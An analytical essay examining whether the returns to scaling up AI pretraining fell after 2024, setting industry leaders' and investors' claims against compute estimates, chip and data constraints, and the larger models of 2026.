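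Altman had an obvious commercial interest in the answer, because OpenAI was losing money and needed investors who expected its models to keep improving. But he also seems to have believed in scaling for a long time. On the podcast of the start-up investor Y Combinator, he partly credited OpenAI's success to a "religious level of belief" in scaling when others thought the idea heretical. He did not say in his post what would improve or by when, so investors could not check the claim.

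### The companies that sell computation

People on X joked that Trump would build the wall that AI was supposedly hitting. Within a week, the chief executives of Microsoft and Nvidia were addressing the question of a wall in front of customers and shareholders, and The Economist's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang dismisses fears that AI has hit a wall* called it a serious business matter.

At Microsoft's Ignite conference on 19 November, Satya Nadella said that scaling laws "are not physical laws", only observed patterns like Moore's law, according to the transcript, *Ignite KEY01* (2024). He welcomed the doubts about scaling because they might push engineers to try new model designs and new kinds of data. He made this concession before announcing a new scaling law for test-time compute, which Marcus later attacked. Marcus took the concession as vindication, and New Savanna's *Gary Marcus vindicated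 on the limits of scaling* (2024) supported his view.

Nadella cited o1 as his example of the new law, then immediately turned to Think Harder, a feature of Microsoft's Copilot that used o1 for difficult problems. He also claimed that AI performance was doubling about every six months, compared with 18 months under Moore's law, but he didn't say what he was measuring.

In January 2025, Nadella (2025) went into more detail in *Bangalore AI Tour Keynote*, saying the pretraining laws would keep working but were getting harder to exploit as models and datasets grew. Part of the difficulty is that the chips in a large training run each process a share of the data and must combine their results before the next step, so one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands. Nadella described test-time compute as a better use of sampling, the process in which a model produces its answer one token at a time.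 This describes how inference scaling works, but he gave no figure for how much an answer improves with ten times more computation, so it isn't a law like Kaplan and colleagues' formulas.

Microsoft had mixed interests. It rents out computing power, so it earns more from customers who pay by use when models think for longer. Copilot subscribers pay a fixed price, so longer thinking adds to Microsoft's expenses. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and was still waiting for Orion.

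Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended pretraining more firmly on a call with investors the next day. According to Computer Weekly, he said pretraining scaling "is intact and it's continuing". Like Nadella, he called it an empirical law and not a physical one, but said the evidence showed it still held. No company had published figures that would let outsiders check this.

Nvidia makes most of the chips for pretraining, post-training and inference, so its sales depend mainly on how much computation its customers buy in total, and little on how they divide it among the three. On its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the company told investors that all three scaling laws, for pretraining, post-training and inference, "remain intact". It described a cycle in which more computation brings better AI, which brings more customers and profit.

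It also listed companies that were "scaling compute aggressively", including Safe Superintelligence. That same month, the company's founder, Ilya Sutskever, told Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. Both statements can be true, since research also needs a lot of chips, so Nvidia's sales can't show whether its customers believe in the scaling laws.

At the Cerebral Valley AI Summit in San Francisco that November, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI said that pretraining on huge amounts of internet data seemed to have "genuinely hit a wall", although progress in AI had not. Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* also quotes Ali Ghodsi of Databricks, who thought ever bigger models were too expensive to be practical, whether or not there was a wall. Both men expected progress to come from the kind of work their companies sell. Scale AI sells data for post-training,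 and Databricks helps businesses build AI with their own data.

People in the industry therefore agreed that AI would keep improving but disagreed about what had happened to pretraining. Huang called it intact, Nadella said it was getting harder, and Wang said it had stopped. Their agreement is weak evidence because all of them needed AI to keep improving. Wang's remark is more informative because his customers included developers who were scaling up pretraining and probably did not want to hear it.

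### Anthropic's two explanations

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded the most to the slowdown view. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog on 23 December 2024, three days after OpenAI announced o3, Clark called the reporting that scaling was hitting a wall "strange" (Willison, 2024). He accepted that the claim was true "in a very narrow sense", because larger models were improving less on difficult benchmarks than their predecessors had. But he thought it was false more broadly, because techniques like those behind o3 meant that scaling was continuing and that the curve had, "if anything", steepened. He said people now had to count the computation used both to train a model and to run it.

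Clark may have been speaking partly from experience, since Anthropic was reportedly disappointed with Claude 3.5 Opus. The claim about the steeper curve is harder to assess. OpenAI had let o3 use enormous amounts of computation on some questions, so its scores look less impressive when plotted against total computation than against training computation alone. Clark wanted to count both training computation and the computation used for answering, but did not say how to combine them. Two months later, Ord proposed a rate for converting between them, though he was unsure of it.

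In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Cerebral Valley audience that nothing he had seen led him to expect a slowdown, and he promised better models "every some number of months". He said people had found an argument against scaling at every stage, the latest being that data was running out. Better models need not be bigger, so he could keep this promise even if Claude 3.5 Opus had been a disappointment.

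Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* gave the fullest explanation in January 2025. DeepSeek had just released R1, which seemed close to the best American reasoning models at a much lower cost, and Nvidia's shares had fallen about 17%. Amodei argued that AI develops in three ways at once.

Amodei's account begins with scaling. He illustrated it with invented numbers, in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. This goes further than the scaling laws, because the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which Amodei co-authored, measured only loss.

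New ideas and better hardware make it cheaper to reach any given level of ability. If an idea doubles efficiency, the model that solves 40% of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level now falls about fourfold each year. He said companies spend the savings on larger training runs because smarter models are so valuable.

Developers also sometimes change what they scale. In 2024, after years of scaling mainly pretraining, they began to add RL as a second stage. They were spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Amodei said companies were rushing to increase the spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

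If he was right, the fast gains from RL would not last. Only three tenfold increases separate $1 million from $1 billion. After that, RL would cost about as much as the largest pretraining runs, and companies could increase RL spending only as fast as their total budgets grew. Amodei acknowledged that the moment was "unique". He wrote that several companies could make good reasoning models for now, but predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone moved further up the scaling curve.

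Amodei used the same reasoning to play down DeepSeek's achievement. By DeepSeek's own figures, its pretrained model, V3, had cost about $6 million, while Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a year earlier. Amodei calculated that with costs falling fourfold a year, and V3 perhaps a factor of two behind on the scaling curve, it would be normal for V3 to cost eight times less, so he thought it was on the existing trend at best.

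Amodei wrote the essay to argue for stricter controls on AI chip exports to China. He thought AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Controls could keep China from getting that many chips. This argument depends on scaling, because if more chips no longer brought better AI, it would matter much less who had them. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it would benefit from the controls, though Amodei denied that they were a way to "duck the competition".

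But he can't be grouped with the accelerationists. At Cerebral Valley, he supported narrow regulation aimed at the worst dangers, such as biological weapons and AI systems that act on their own. He also mocked Marc Andreessen's argument that AI can't be dangerous because it is "just math", replying that a brain is just math too.

### Investors who saw a ceiling

Andreessen described a slowdown before the newspapers did. On a podcast released on 5 November 2024, four days before The Information's report, he recalled that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had been far ahead of everything else two years earlier. He said six models were now about equally good, and he thought they were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". His business partner, Ben Horowitz, said GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5 by less than earlier OpenAI models had improved on their predecessors. The remark that more chips no longer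 brought smarter models also came from one of the two men.

Their evidence is not very strong. Six companies could have reached the same level because nobody can go further, or because five have caught up with a leader that has not yet released its next model. Horowitz's comparison is also doubtful, since even a graph from Marcus, one of the critics, shows scores on the word puzzle Connections rising sharply from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

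The slowdown these investors described could help some of their own investments. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had earmarked $2.25 billion for AI applications and infrastructure that year. Companies that build applications pay for access to models, and that access would become cheaper if six equally good models competed on price. Marcus predicted the same price war and thought it would ruin investors. It would hurt people who had bought OpenAI shares at a high price, but it could help those who had backed OpenAI's customers.

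Andreessen Horowitz did not settle on one view of the slowdown. In October 2025 its podcast ran an episode, *Is AI Slowing Down* (Labenz and Torenberg, 2025), whose full title includes the guest's opinion that this is the wrong question. By April 2026, in *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (a16z, 2026), Andreessen was comparing scaling laws to Moore's law and arguing that both utopians and doomers expected change too quickly.

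### Chau's charge against the "AI Doomers"

Brian Chau, a writer who opposes AI regulation, used the slowdown to accuse AI-risk advocates of moving the goalposts. In *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns*, published in From the New World, he wrote that he had been predicting diminishing returns for years, and that within a week of Bloomberg's report "numerous AI Doomers" had begun to call them obvious. He thought the belief that scaling would never reach diminishing returns had been "the exact premise" of their failed legislation, a reference to California's vetoed SB 1047.

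He explained the sudden change as a preference cascade, in which opinion shifts so quickly that even committed believers pretend they had always thought the opposite. His earlier examples were Covid lockdowns and corporate diversity programmes. He complained that people forgive the losing side after each cascade, leaving it free to try again. He wanted the public to remember this time, so that AI-risk advocates would have less influence when they next proposed a law.

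Around 2022, effective altruists paid for Chau to attend their conferences and disagree with them. He says that whenever he brought up published evidence of slowing progress, they answered with hypothetical questions about AI systems improving themselves or becoming a new species. He also accuses members of several philanthropic foundations of lying to him about what they would fund, but the accusation rests on private conversations that readers can't check.

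Chau thinks a slowdown strengthens the case for acceleration. He thinks people should always have asked whether AI research was going too slowly and what breakthroughs it needed to keep its pace. He blames the advocates for some of the delay, arguing that their campaigns distracted from engineering questions, such as how few bits a computer can use for each number in a model. The employees who spoke to reporters in November gave other causes, mainly a shortage of good training text. SB 1047 never became law, so it could not have slowed anyone down directly.

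Chau also counts Newsom among the allies who stopped the bill. But Newsom had objected partly because the bill might miss dangerous smaller models, whereas Chau thinks the movement behind it was "entirely unscientific". His accusation that the advocates moved the goalposts depends on what they had claimed before November and on which kind of diminishing returns he means, and he quotes none of them.

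### Sacks's best case

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made a more careful argument in a post titled "A Best Case Scenario for AI?" on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the whole post.

Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives" predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar benchmark scores and companies kept overtaking one another, which "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". He added that models were specialising, for example in coding or mathematics, whereas a takeoff would have produced a single model that was best at everything.

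He called this a "Goldilocks" situation. Five large American companies were competing, so no company or government could easily control AI alone. He most feared companies and government combining their power, for example if officials used the companies' safety teams to censor people. Free models that anyone can modify offered 80–90% of the ability at 10–20% of the cost, and start-ups could build specialised products on the general models. People still had to set the goals, supply context and check the results, so he thought predictions of mass unemployment were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

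Sacks wrote that the models were improving strongly in quality and price, and he warned that the situation could change. His argument was about the leader's margin over its rivals rather than the overall pace of progress. The argument also counts against some of the companies' predictions, including Amodei's expectation that AI would surpass almost all people by 2027. The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the post on Marginal Revolution for a similar reason. He was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against extreme predictions, both destructive and utopian.

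The public scores supported Sacks. GPT-5 beat Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified by only 0.4 points. Amodei had predicted in January that the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models would end rapidly, but seven months later it had not. It is reasonable to expect some sign before one company pulls away from the others, and the products on sale showed none.

But Sacks's argument shows only that a takeoff had not happened by August 2025, and few advocates had said it would. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario with a rapid takeoff, puts it in 2027, and its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's own median date is later. Sacks could also compare only released models. OpenAI already had a stronger reasoning model, not available to the public, that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer.

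Permanent competition would help prevent a single AI system or company from taking control, but it would do little to stop someone from using one of several good models to make a biological weapon. Models that anyone can modify, which Sacks favors, could make that harder to prevent. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* added that today's leaders might not last, citing Google, which came to dominate internet search after earlier companies seemed to have won it.

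Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, couldn't tell which five companies Sacks meant. He also reported that Sacks's investment firm, Craft Ventures, had moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when Sacks joined the White House, which weakens the suspicion that Sacks was praising his own investments. But Sacks still had a political interest in the conclusion, since he served a government that wanted American companies to win the AI race.

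Zvi Mowshowitz accused Sacks of repeating Nvidia's talking points almost word for word. He rejected the view, which he attributed to Sacks and others, that all companies' models were about the same and had stopped improving. He had changed his main model several times that year, and he thought nobody would still choose a model from January for ordinary work. This is a poor answer to Sacks's August post, because Sacks had said there that models were improving and that companies kept overtaking each other. Mowshowitz also conceded that the competition was closer than people would have expected.

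Mowshowitz was more convincing when he concluded that GPT-5 had only given officials a new argument for what they were already doing. Before it came out, the administration had been treating the AI race as a contest for market share and had agreed to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates. These earlier policies also weaken Lovely's suggestion that the mistaken story about GPT-5 affected the decision on H20 chips.

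### "Effectively proven wrong"

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, went further than Sacks. In a post on X after GPT-5's release, he called the notion of imminent AGI a distraction that had been "harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and promised to write more separately. When Mowshowitz replied, GPT-5 was the only evidence he had seen from Krishnan.

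Mowshowitz's answer depended on what Krishnan meant by "imminent". If he meant the next six months, or perhaps a year, Mowshowitz thought the view was reasonable, because GPT-5 gave some idea of what OpenAI was about to release. If he meant the next several years, the period that matters for policy, one product could not prove anything. Mowshowitz compared the claim to saying in 1911 that earlier warnings of a great European war had been a fever dream because no war had started yet. The comparison shows that a warning can be right before the event, but not that this one is, since people have also warned of many wars that never came.

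Others thought the name GPT-5 had misled Krishnan. A pseudonymous commentator called Prinz pointed out that OpenAI could have given the name to o3 four months earlier, or saved it for its Olympiad model about four months later, but had used it for a cheap, fast model. Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI risk, thought OpenAI had overhyped GPT-5 and that the model's performance was about in line with the trend. Transformer's judgement that GPT-5 was not much bigger than its predecessors also suggests that the name was misleading.

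One of Mowshowitz's readers warned against assuming that a small model was cheap to train. The reader estimated that OpenAI could have pretrained GPT-5 with about ten times the computation its size required, then used the same amount of chip time on RL. At $2–3 per chip-hour, this would have cost between $700 million and $1 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed these figures. If the estimate is roughly right, GPT-5 was a test of a large increase in training computation, though not of a larger model.

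Mowshowitz also doubted predictions from his own side of the argument with Krishnan. On 31 August, Clark said that Anthropic was still "pretty well on track" to be able to build extremely powerful AI by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz said he would be very surprised if that happened. He was puzzled that Clark had not become more cautious after Amodei's earlier forecasts fell short. In March 2025, Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but Mowshowitz put the real figure at about 40%.

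Jason Calacanis, a friend of Sacks who hosts a podcast with him, did not share his view of the future. He predicted that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers with robots before 2030. Mowshowitz thought this was nonsense unless superintelligence arrived first, and he wondered whether Sacks and Krishnan would say that the prediction had been proven wrong too.

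## Did the returns to pretraining really fall?

No company has published the measurements that would show what went wrong with the big training runs of 2024. Outsiders have inferred four possible explanations from chip counts, prices and executives' remarks. The scaling law may have stopped holding. Developers may have run short of good text. The runs may have failed for ordinary engineering reasons. Or the companies may have had too few chips for the next big increase in scale, and found cheaper ways to improve their models while they waited.

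Each explanation would produce different evidence. If the scaling law had broken, every company should see weaker results, and they should continue as models grow. If one company had made an engineering mistake, its rivals could still succeed at the same size. A shortage of text would make each improvement smaller without ending progress. If chips were the problem, nobody had yet run the experiment that people said had failed.

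### How large the runs were

Leading developers rarely disclose how much computation they use to train their models, so most of the figures in this debate come from Epoch AI. Epoch AI calculates the total when it knows either the chips and the training time or the size of the model and its data. Otherwise it infers the total from benchmark scores.

| Model | Estimated training computation (FLOP) | Basis |
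|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10<sup>25</sup> | Chips and training time |
| GPT-4o | 3.8×10<sup>25</sup> | Apparently benchmark scores |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2×10<sup>25</sup> | Size of model and data, while Meta was still training it |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4×10<sup>25</sup> | Apparently benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5×10<sup>26</sup> | Speculation from what smaller Claude models cost |
| Grok 3 | 4.6×10<sup>26</sup> | Chips, training time and xAI's statements |
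| Grok 4 | about 5×10<sup>26</sup> | xAI's statements, which are often vague |
| GPT-5 | No figure, but very likely less than GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's methods, timetable and costs |

Epoch's researchers inferred the GPT-4.5 figure, 6.4×10<sup>25</sup>, from the model's scores. They fit a curve to models whose training computation they knew, then found the point on it that matched GPT-4.5's scores. The figure therefore can't be used to test whether GPT-4.5 was as good as its size predicted, because the method assumes it was. When the researchers tried the method on models of known size, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

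There is better evidence about GPT-4.5's chips. In an analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time, for 90 to 165 days, or between 86 million and 396 million chip-hours. Epoch AI gives the H100's peak speed as 9.89×10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. If the run achieved a third of that speed, the share reported for GPT-4, it used between 1.0×10<sup>26</sup> and 4.7×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 5 to 22 times as much as GPT-4. On Kaplan's exponent, that increase lowers loss by 8% to 14%, compared with 19% for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so OpenAI should have expected a smaller jump even if nothing went wrong.

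*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a post by the blogger tmychow, is the nearest thing to a public test of whether GPT-4.5 performed as well as its size would predict. In 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The blogger assumed that Meta's methods hardly changed in that time, so differences in the models' scores would mostly reflect computation. Extending the trend to ten times GPT-4's computation gave a prediction for GPT-4.5, which the real model matched or exceeded.

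That is mild evidence against the claim that the scaling law broke. But the extrapolation is long, because the largest Llama 3 model used about 3.8×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the blogger's figure for GPT-4.5 is more than six times that. It also applies a trend in Meta's models to OpenAI's. A reader objected in a comment that post-training had become more effective between generations, and perhaps more focused on the tests, and that nobody can separate the two effects without the base models.

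The result seems to clash with Epoch's table, in which GPT-4.5's scores match those of a run only a quarter as large, but the two comparisons use different baselines. Epoch's curve includes only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, so it compares GPT-4.5 with better training recipes. GPT-4.5 may have done about as well as Meta's 2024 recipe would have done at that size, but rather badly compared with what other developers were getting from the same compute. That would suggest an inefficient run more than a failure of the scaling law. However, the fourfold gap is within the method's error, which can reach a factor of five.

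Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times as much computation as GPT-4. Tripling the computation lowers loss by about 5% on Kaplan's exponent, so most of the models people were judging in 2024 and 2025 couldn't have shown much about whether the returns to pretraining had fallen.

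### Enough chips for one more step

OpenAI had made each full version of GPT about a hundred times larger than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that another such step in 2025 would have taken a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. It used estimates by Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who thought that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of the year and that the run would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. The run would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which You thought "would be pretty irresponsible" because the company needed them to serve users and test new ideas.

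The estimate of 200,000 is generous to OpenAI. That many H100s would finish in 90 days only if they ran at about 65% of peak speed. At the one third reported for GPT-4, the run needs about 390,000 chips, or else nearly six months. GPT-4's own hardware gives the same answer. OpenAI reportedly trained it on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and You considers an H100 about three times as good. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is 48 times GPT-4's, so it needs 25,000 × 48 ÷ 3, or 400,000 chips. (Transformer's article also mentions 800,000, but that is for a full hundred times GPT-4, which would be about 2×10<sup>27</sup>.)

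By one estimate in the article, OpenAI used 44% of its computation to answer users. That leaves about 280,000 chips for everything else. The run would have needed over 70% of them on You's minimum and more than all of them at GPT-4's efficiency.

Money was less of an obstacle for OpenAI than gathering that many chips at once, preferably in one place. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost between $0.9 billion and $1.7 billion, and Epoch's researchers put the company's projected research and development computing for 2025 at about $9 billion. Transformer's article named only one site that people thought big enough, xAI's Colossus in Memphis. OpenAI had already run into this problem with GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said the necessary computation "was not available as part of one cluster", so OpenAI trained the model across several, according to a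 passage quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model.

People also expected larger models sooner than the computing capacity for them could be built. A hundredfold step every two years requires ten times more computing capacity each year, which You called unrealistic. A hundredfold step every three years requires about five times more each year, which is roughly how fast the computation behind frontier language models has grown since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the next step after GPT-4 would have come in March 2026, so anyone who expected it in 2024 was early.

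xAI is hard to reconcile with the chip-shortage explanation, because it had the chips and used them. Epoch AI estimates that its Grok 4 run cost about $490 million and took 246 million H100-hours. Yet according to Transformer's article, people did not consider Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which used less compute. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said xAI had tried to "brute force" a result while its rivals worked on better algorithms. That is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for any large model that disappoints.

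Grok 4 is weaker evidence about pretraining than its size suggests. The estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are nearly equal, so Grok 4 can hardly have had a much bigger pretraining run. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI advertised ten times as much computation for RL. The fifteenfold step from Grok 2 to Grok 3, Marcus's main example, is a better test, but it should have lowered loss by only 13%.

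### Why OpenAI made GPT-5 with less

The chip shortage explains why OpenAI did not go far beyond GPT-4.5, but not why it scaled back. Researchers at Epoch AI think it did so because post-training had become a cheaper way to improve models. Until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining one. By the researchers' rough estimate, a developer using these methods could cut pretraining computation tenfold and get an equally good model.

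They illustrate this with round numbers. Suppose a model like GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same result would take $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The researchers warn that the tenfold saving in pretraining is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks. The $200 million is also only illustrative. In a footnote, they say GPT-4.5 probably cost somewhat less than Grok 4's $500 million.

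According to the researchers, OpenAI didn't have time to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 or to use much more of them on a small model. Developers have to write tasks and then test post-training recipes by running the model on many of them, which is slower and more expensive with a larger model. Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding, and people had been expecting something called GPT-5 since November 2023. OpenAI may also have chosen a small model to give users cheaper answers. The researchers are unsure how much that mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a big one.

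None of this comes from OpenAI, but it fits the public facts better than the estimate by Mowshowitz's reader, who thought GPT-5 had received about ten times the pretraining its size called for. Like Amodei, the researchers expected the cheap gains to end, and they doubted that post-training could keep growing at that pace for "much more than a year". They expected OpenAI to return to bigger runs and thought GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expected the same and wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

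The blogger tmychow gave another reason to expect a return to scaling up pretraining. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per answer is expensive to run, so at some point a larger model that needs fewer tokens becomes cheaper. On this view, pretraining was poor value for a while, but that doesn't mean extra computation had become less effective at reducing the loss.

### What a shortage of text would do

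In June 2024, Epoch AI's researchers projected that public human-written text would run out between 2026 and 2032. Even the early end of that range is more than a year after Orion's troubles. In 2025 they still listed a shortage of good pretraining data among the possible limits on larger runs, but gave no new date.

The total stock of text matters less than how fast a developer's need for it grows. Under the Chinchilla rule, ten times the computation requires only about three times as much text. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would need about seven times as much text as GPT-4 did.

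Suppose a developer could find no new text at all. The Chinchilla formula shows what that would cost. GPT-4 reportedly had 280 billion active parameters (it uses only part of its network for each token) and 13 trillion tokens of training text. Putting those figures into the formula gives a loss of 0.140 above the floor. This is how that excess shrinks with more computation:

| Computation compared with GPT-4 | Excess loss if model and text both grow | Excess loss if only the model grows |
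|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| 10 times | 0.099 | 0.111 |
| 100 times | 0.070 | 0.098 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.087 |

With ten times the computation and no new text, the excess still falls by about 20%, compared with 29% if there were enough text. A second tenfold increase without new text brings less than half the gain it would with enough text. GPT-4.5 used between 5 and 22 times GPT-4's computation, so if OpenAI had run out of text altogether, it would have lost perhaps a third of the expected improvement, which is substantial but hardly enough to turn a success into a failure.

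This is only a rough guide. DeepMind fitted the formula to much smaller models, which used the whole network for every token. The formula also treats all text alike, whereas OpenAI's employees were complaining about a lack of code in particular. A developer who adds worse and worse web pages will get worse results than the middle column shows. On the other hand, people on AI forums have argued that companies saw the problem coming and could train on the same text several times, but that is inference from outsiders.

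### Trouble at OpenAI in particular

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, claimed in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the whole GPT-5 series up to then used GPT-4o's base model. According to them, all of OpenAI's gains over 18 months had come from post-training.

This claim comes from outside OpenAI, though it agrees with other outside estimates. Epoch AI had already presumed that the o-series reused GPT-4o's base model, and estimated GPT-4o's training compute at 1×10<sup>25</sup> to 5×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If GPT-5 had the same base, it would have needed more compute for RL than for pretraining to reach even the low estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. If Kourabi and Patel are right, the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 doesn't show that bigger base models had stopped helping, because OpenAI didn't use one for GPT-5.

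They also wrote that OpenAI had "now fixed their pretraining problems", and that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had gained significantly from scaling up pretraining. Their colleagues Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) called GPT-4.5 "failed" in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*. If the problems were mainly OpenAI's, the scaling law probably still held. The *Journal*'s account of new problems in each large run fits this explanation. So does training across several sites, since more hardware in more places means more can break. Tootoonchian thought that the next tenfold step would depend on fault tolerance, a run's ability to continue when parts of it fail.

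But OpenAI wasn't the only company with an underwhelming large model. Anthropic had not released Claude 3.5 Opus, and Meta had not released Behemoth, by the time GPT-5 came out. Behemoth is a weak example, because the estimate in Epoch's table is only two and a half times GPT-4's. Claude 3.5 Opus is harder to explain as one company's bad engineering, and Kourabi and Patel's claim about Anthropic's gains has to refer to a later or unreleased model.

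### Gemini 3 and the larger models of 2026

When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, credited its gains to improvements in both pretraining and post-training. He said the step up from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the company had seen, with "no walls in sight". This is the most direct statement by a developer that pretraining was still producing gains. But Vinyals had a product to promote, and he did not say how much pretraining and post-training had each contributed.

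Kourabi and Patel give some evidence for his emphasis on pretraining. They believe Google used less than 5% as much computation on post-training as on pretraining for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the share was still small for Gemini 3 compared with its rivals. But Kan and colleagues, from the same firm as Kourabi and Patel, give some evidence against it. They report that in 2025 Google had a budget of at least $100 million for buying difficult science questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam, a prominent benchmark, and they think it "no coincidence" that Gemini 3 Pro then improved so much on that benchmark.

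"Better pretraining" doesn't necessarily mean more computation, either. According to one outside account, Gemini 3 has the same number of parameters as Gemini 2.5, about a trillion. If so, the gains from pretraining came from better data, more data, or better methods, and they only partly support the strong scaling hypothesis.

What people know about the 2026 models comes from sources of very different quality.

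Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview described the model as a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. The claim that it was bigger came from a leak. According to TBPN Digest (2026), which summarised the leaked material in March, Mythos belonged to a new series called Capybara that Anthropic had designed to be larger and more intelligent. Kan and colleagues identify Capybara as the codename of Anthropic's newest pretrained model, and add that Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus but needs fewer tokens for the same problem, as tmychow had predicted larger models would. Forum writers have estimated the model's size from its price, but price also reflects demand and profit margins, so those estimates are little better than guesses.

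On 2 April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud, "a new base, as a new pre-train" and said it drew on perhaps two years of research (quoted in Thompson 2026, *GPT 6*). Kan and colleagues describe it as OpenAI's first increase in pretraining since GPT-4.5. OpenAI charged developers twice as much for it as for GPT-5.4, but far less than for GPT-4.5. One forum commenter suggested that it might be GPT-4.5's base model with the RL that model had never received, but Brockman's description of a new pretrain counts against this.

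GPT-5.5 is another example of why chip counts are poor evidence about pretraining. Nvidia and OpenAI both said that OpenAI trained it on a cluster of 100,000 new Nvidia chips, but Kan and colleagues say that only the RL stage, not pretraining, ran at that scale. In March 2026, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was training what might be the best model in the world at its site in Abilene, Texas. Thompson takes this to mean GPT-6, while a forum writer takes it to mean RL on GPT-5.5.

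OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the same number. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credited "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". If "largest training run" covers pretraining and RL together, the prediction that GPT-6 would use more computation than GPT-4.5 was correct. OpenAI's launch statements don't make clear whether it pretrained a bigger base model than GPT-4.5's.

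Outsiders can't fill the gap from the chip count. A hundred thousand H100s running for three months at a third of peak speed would do about 2.6×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, half the estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI's chips in Texas are newer and faster, so the total was probably higher, but calculating it also requires the length of the run. Thompson dates Astra's pretraining from about January to July 2026, and those dates are his own. In September 2026 Epoch AI's summary of its data still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though there may be larger runs that haven't been disclosed. No public figure shows that anyone has completed a pretraining run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which You had estimated would not happen until 2027.

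Even so, the 2026 models count against the idea that scaling up pretraining was finished. Anthropic and OpenAI can see their own loss curves, and both appear to have paid for larger base models after the disappointments of 2024. They might be repeating a mistake, but they had much better information than outsiders. The prices suggest that a model too expensive to sell widely in early 2025 had become worth selling a year later, as chips improved and post-training got more out of each base model. That would be a change in the value of pretraining, and it would not answer the question about the loss.

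### A test that would settle it

To test whether the scaling law held, a developer would keep the architecture, mixture of text and training method the same and change only the scale. It would train a series of small models and use them to predict the loss of a model at least ten times larger than GPT-4 on text that none of the models had seen. It would write down the prediction before the large run and publish the predicted and actual losses afterwards. If the actual loss was higher, the developer could repeat part of the run with more text, or look for hardware faults, to see whether data or engineering was the cause.

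In a second stage, the developer would test usefulness by giving the small and large base models the same post-training and comparing them on tasks hard enough that no model came close to a perfect score. The result would show how much of a product's improvement comes from its base model.

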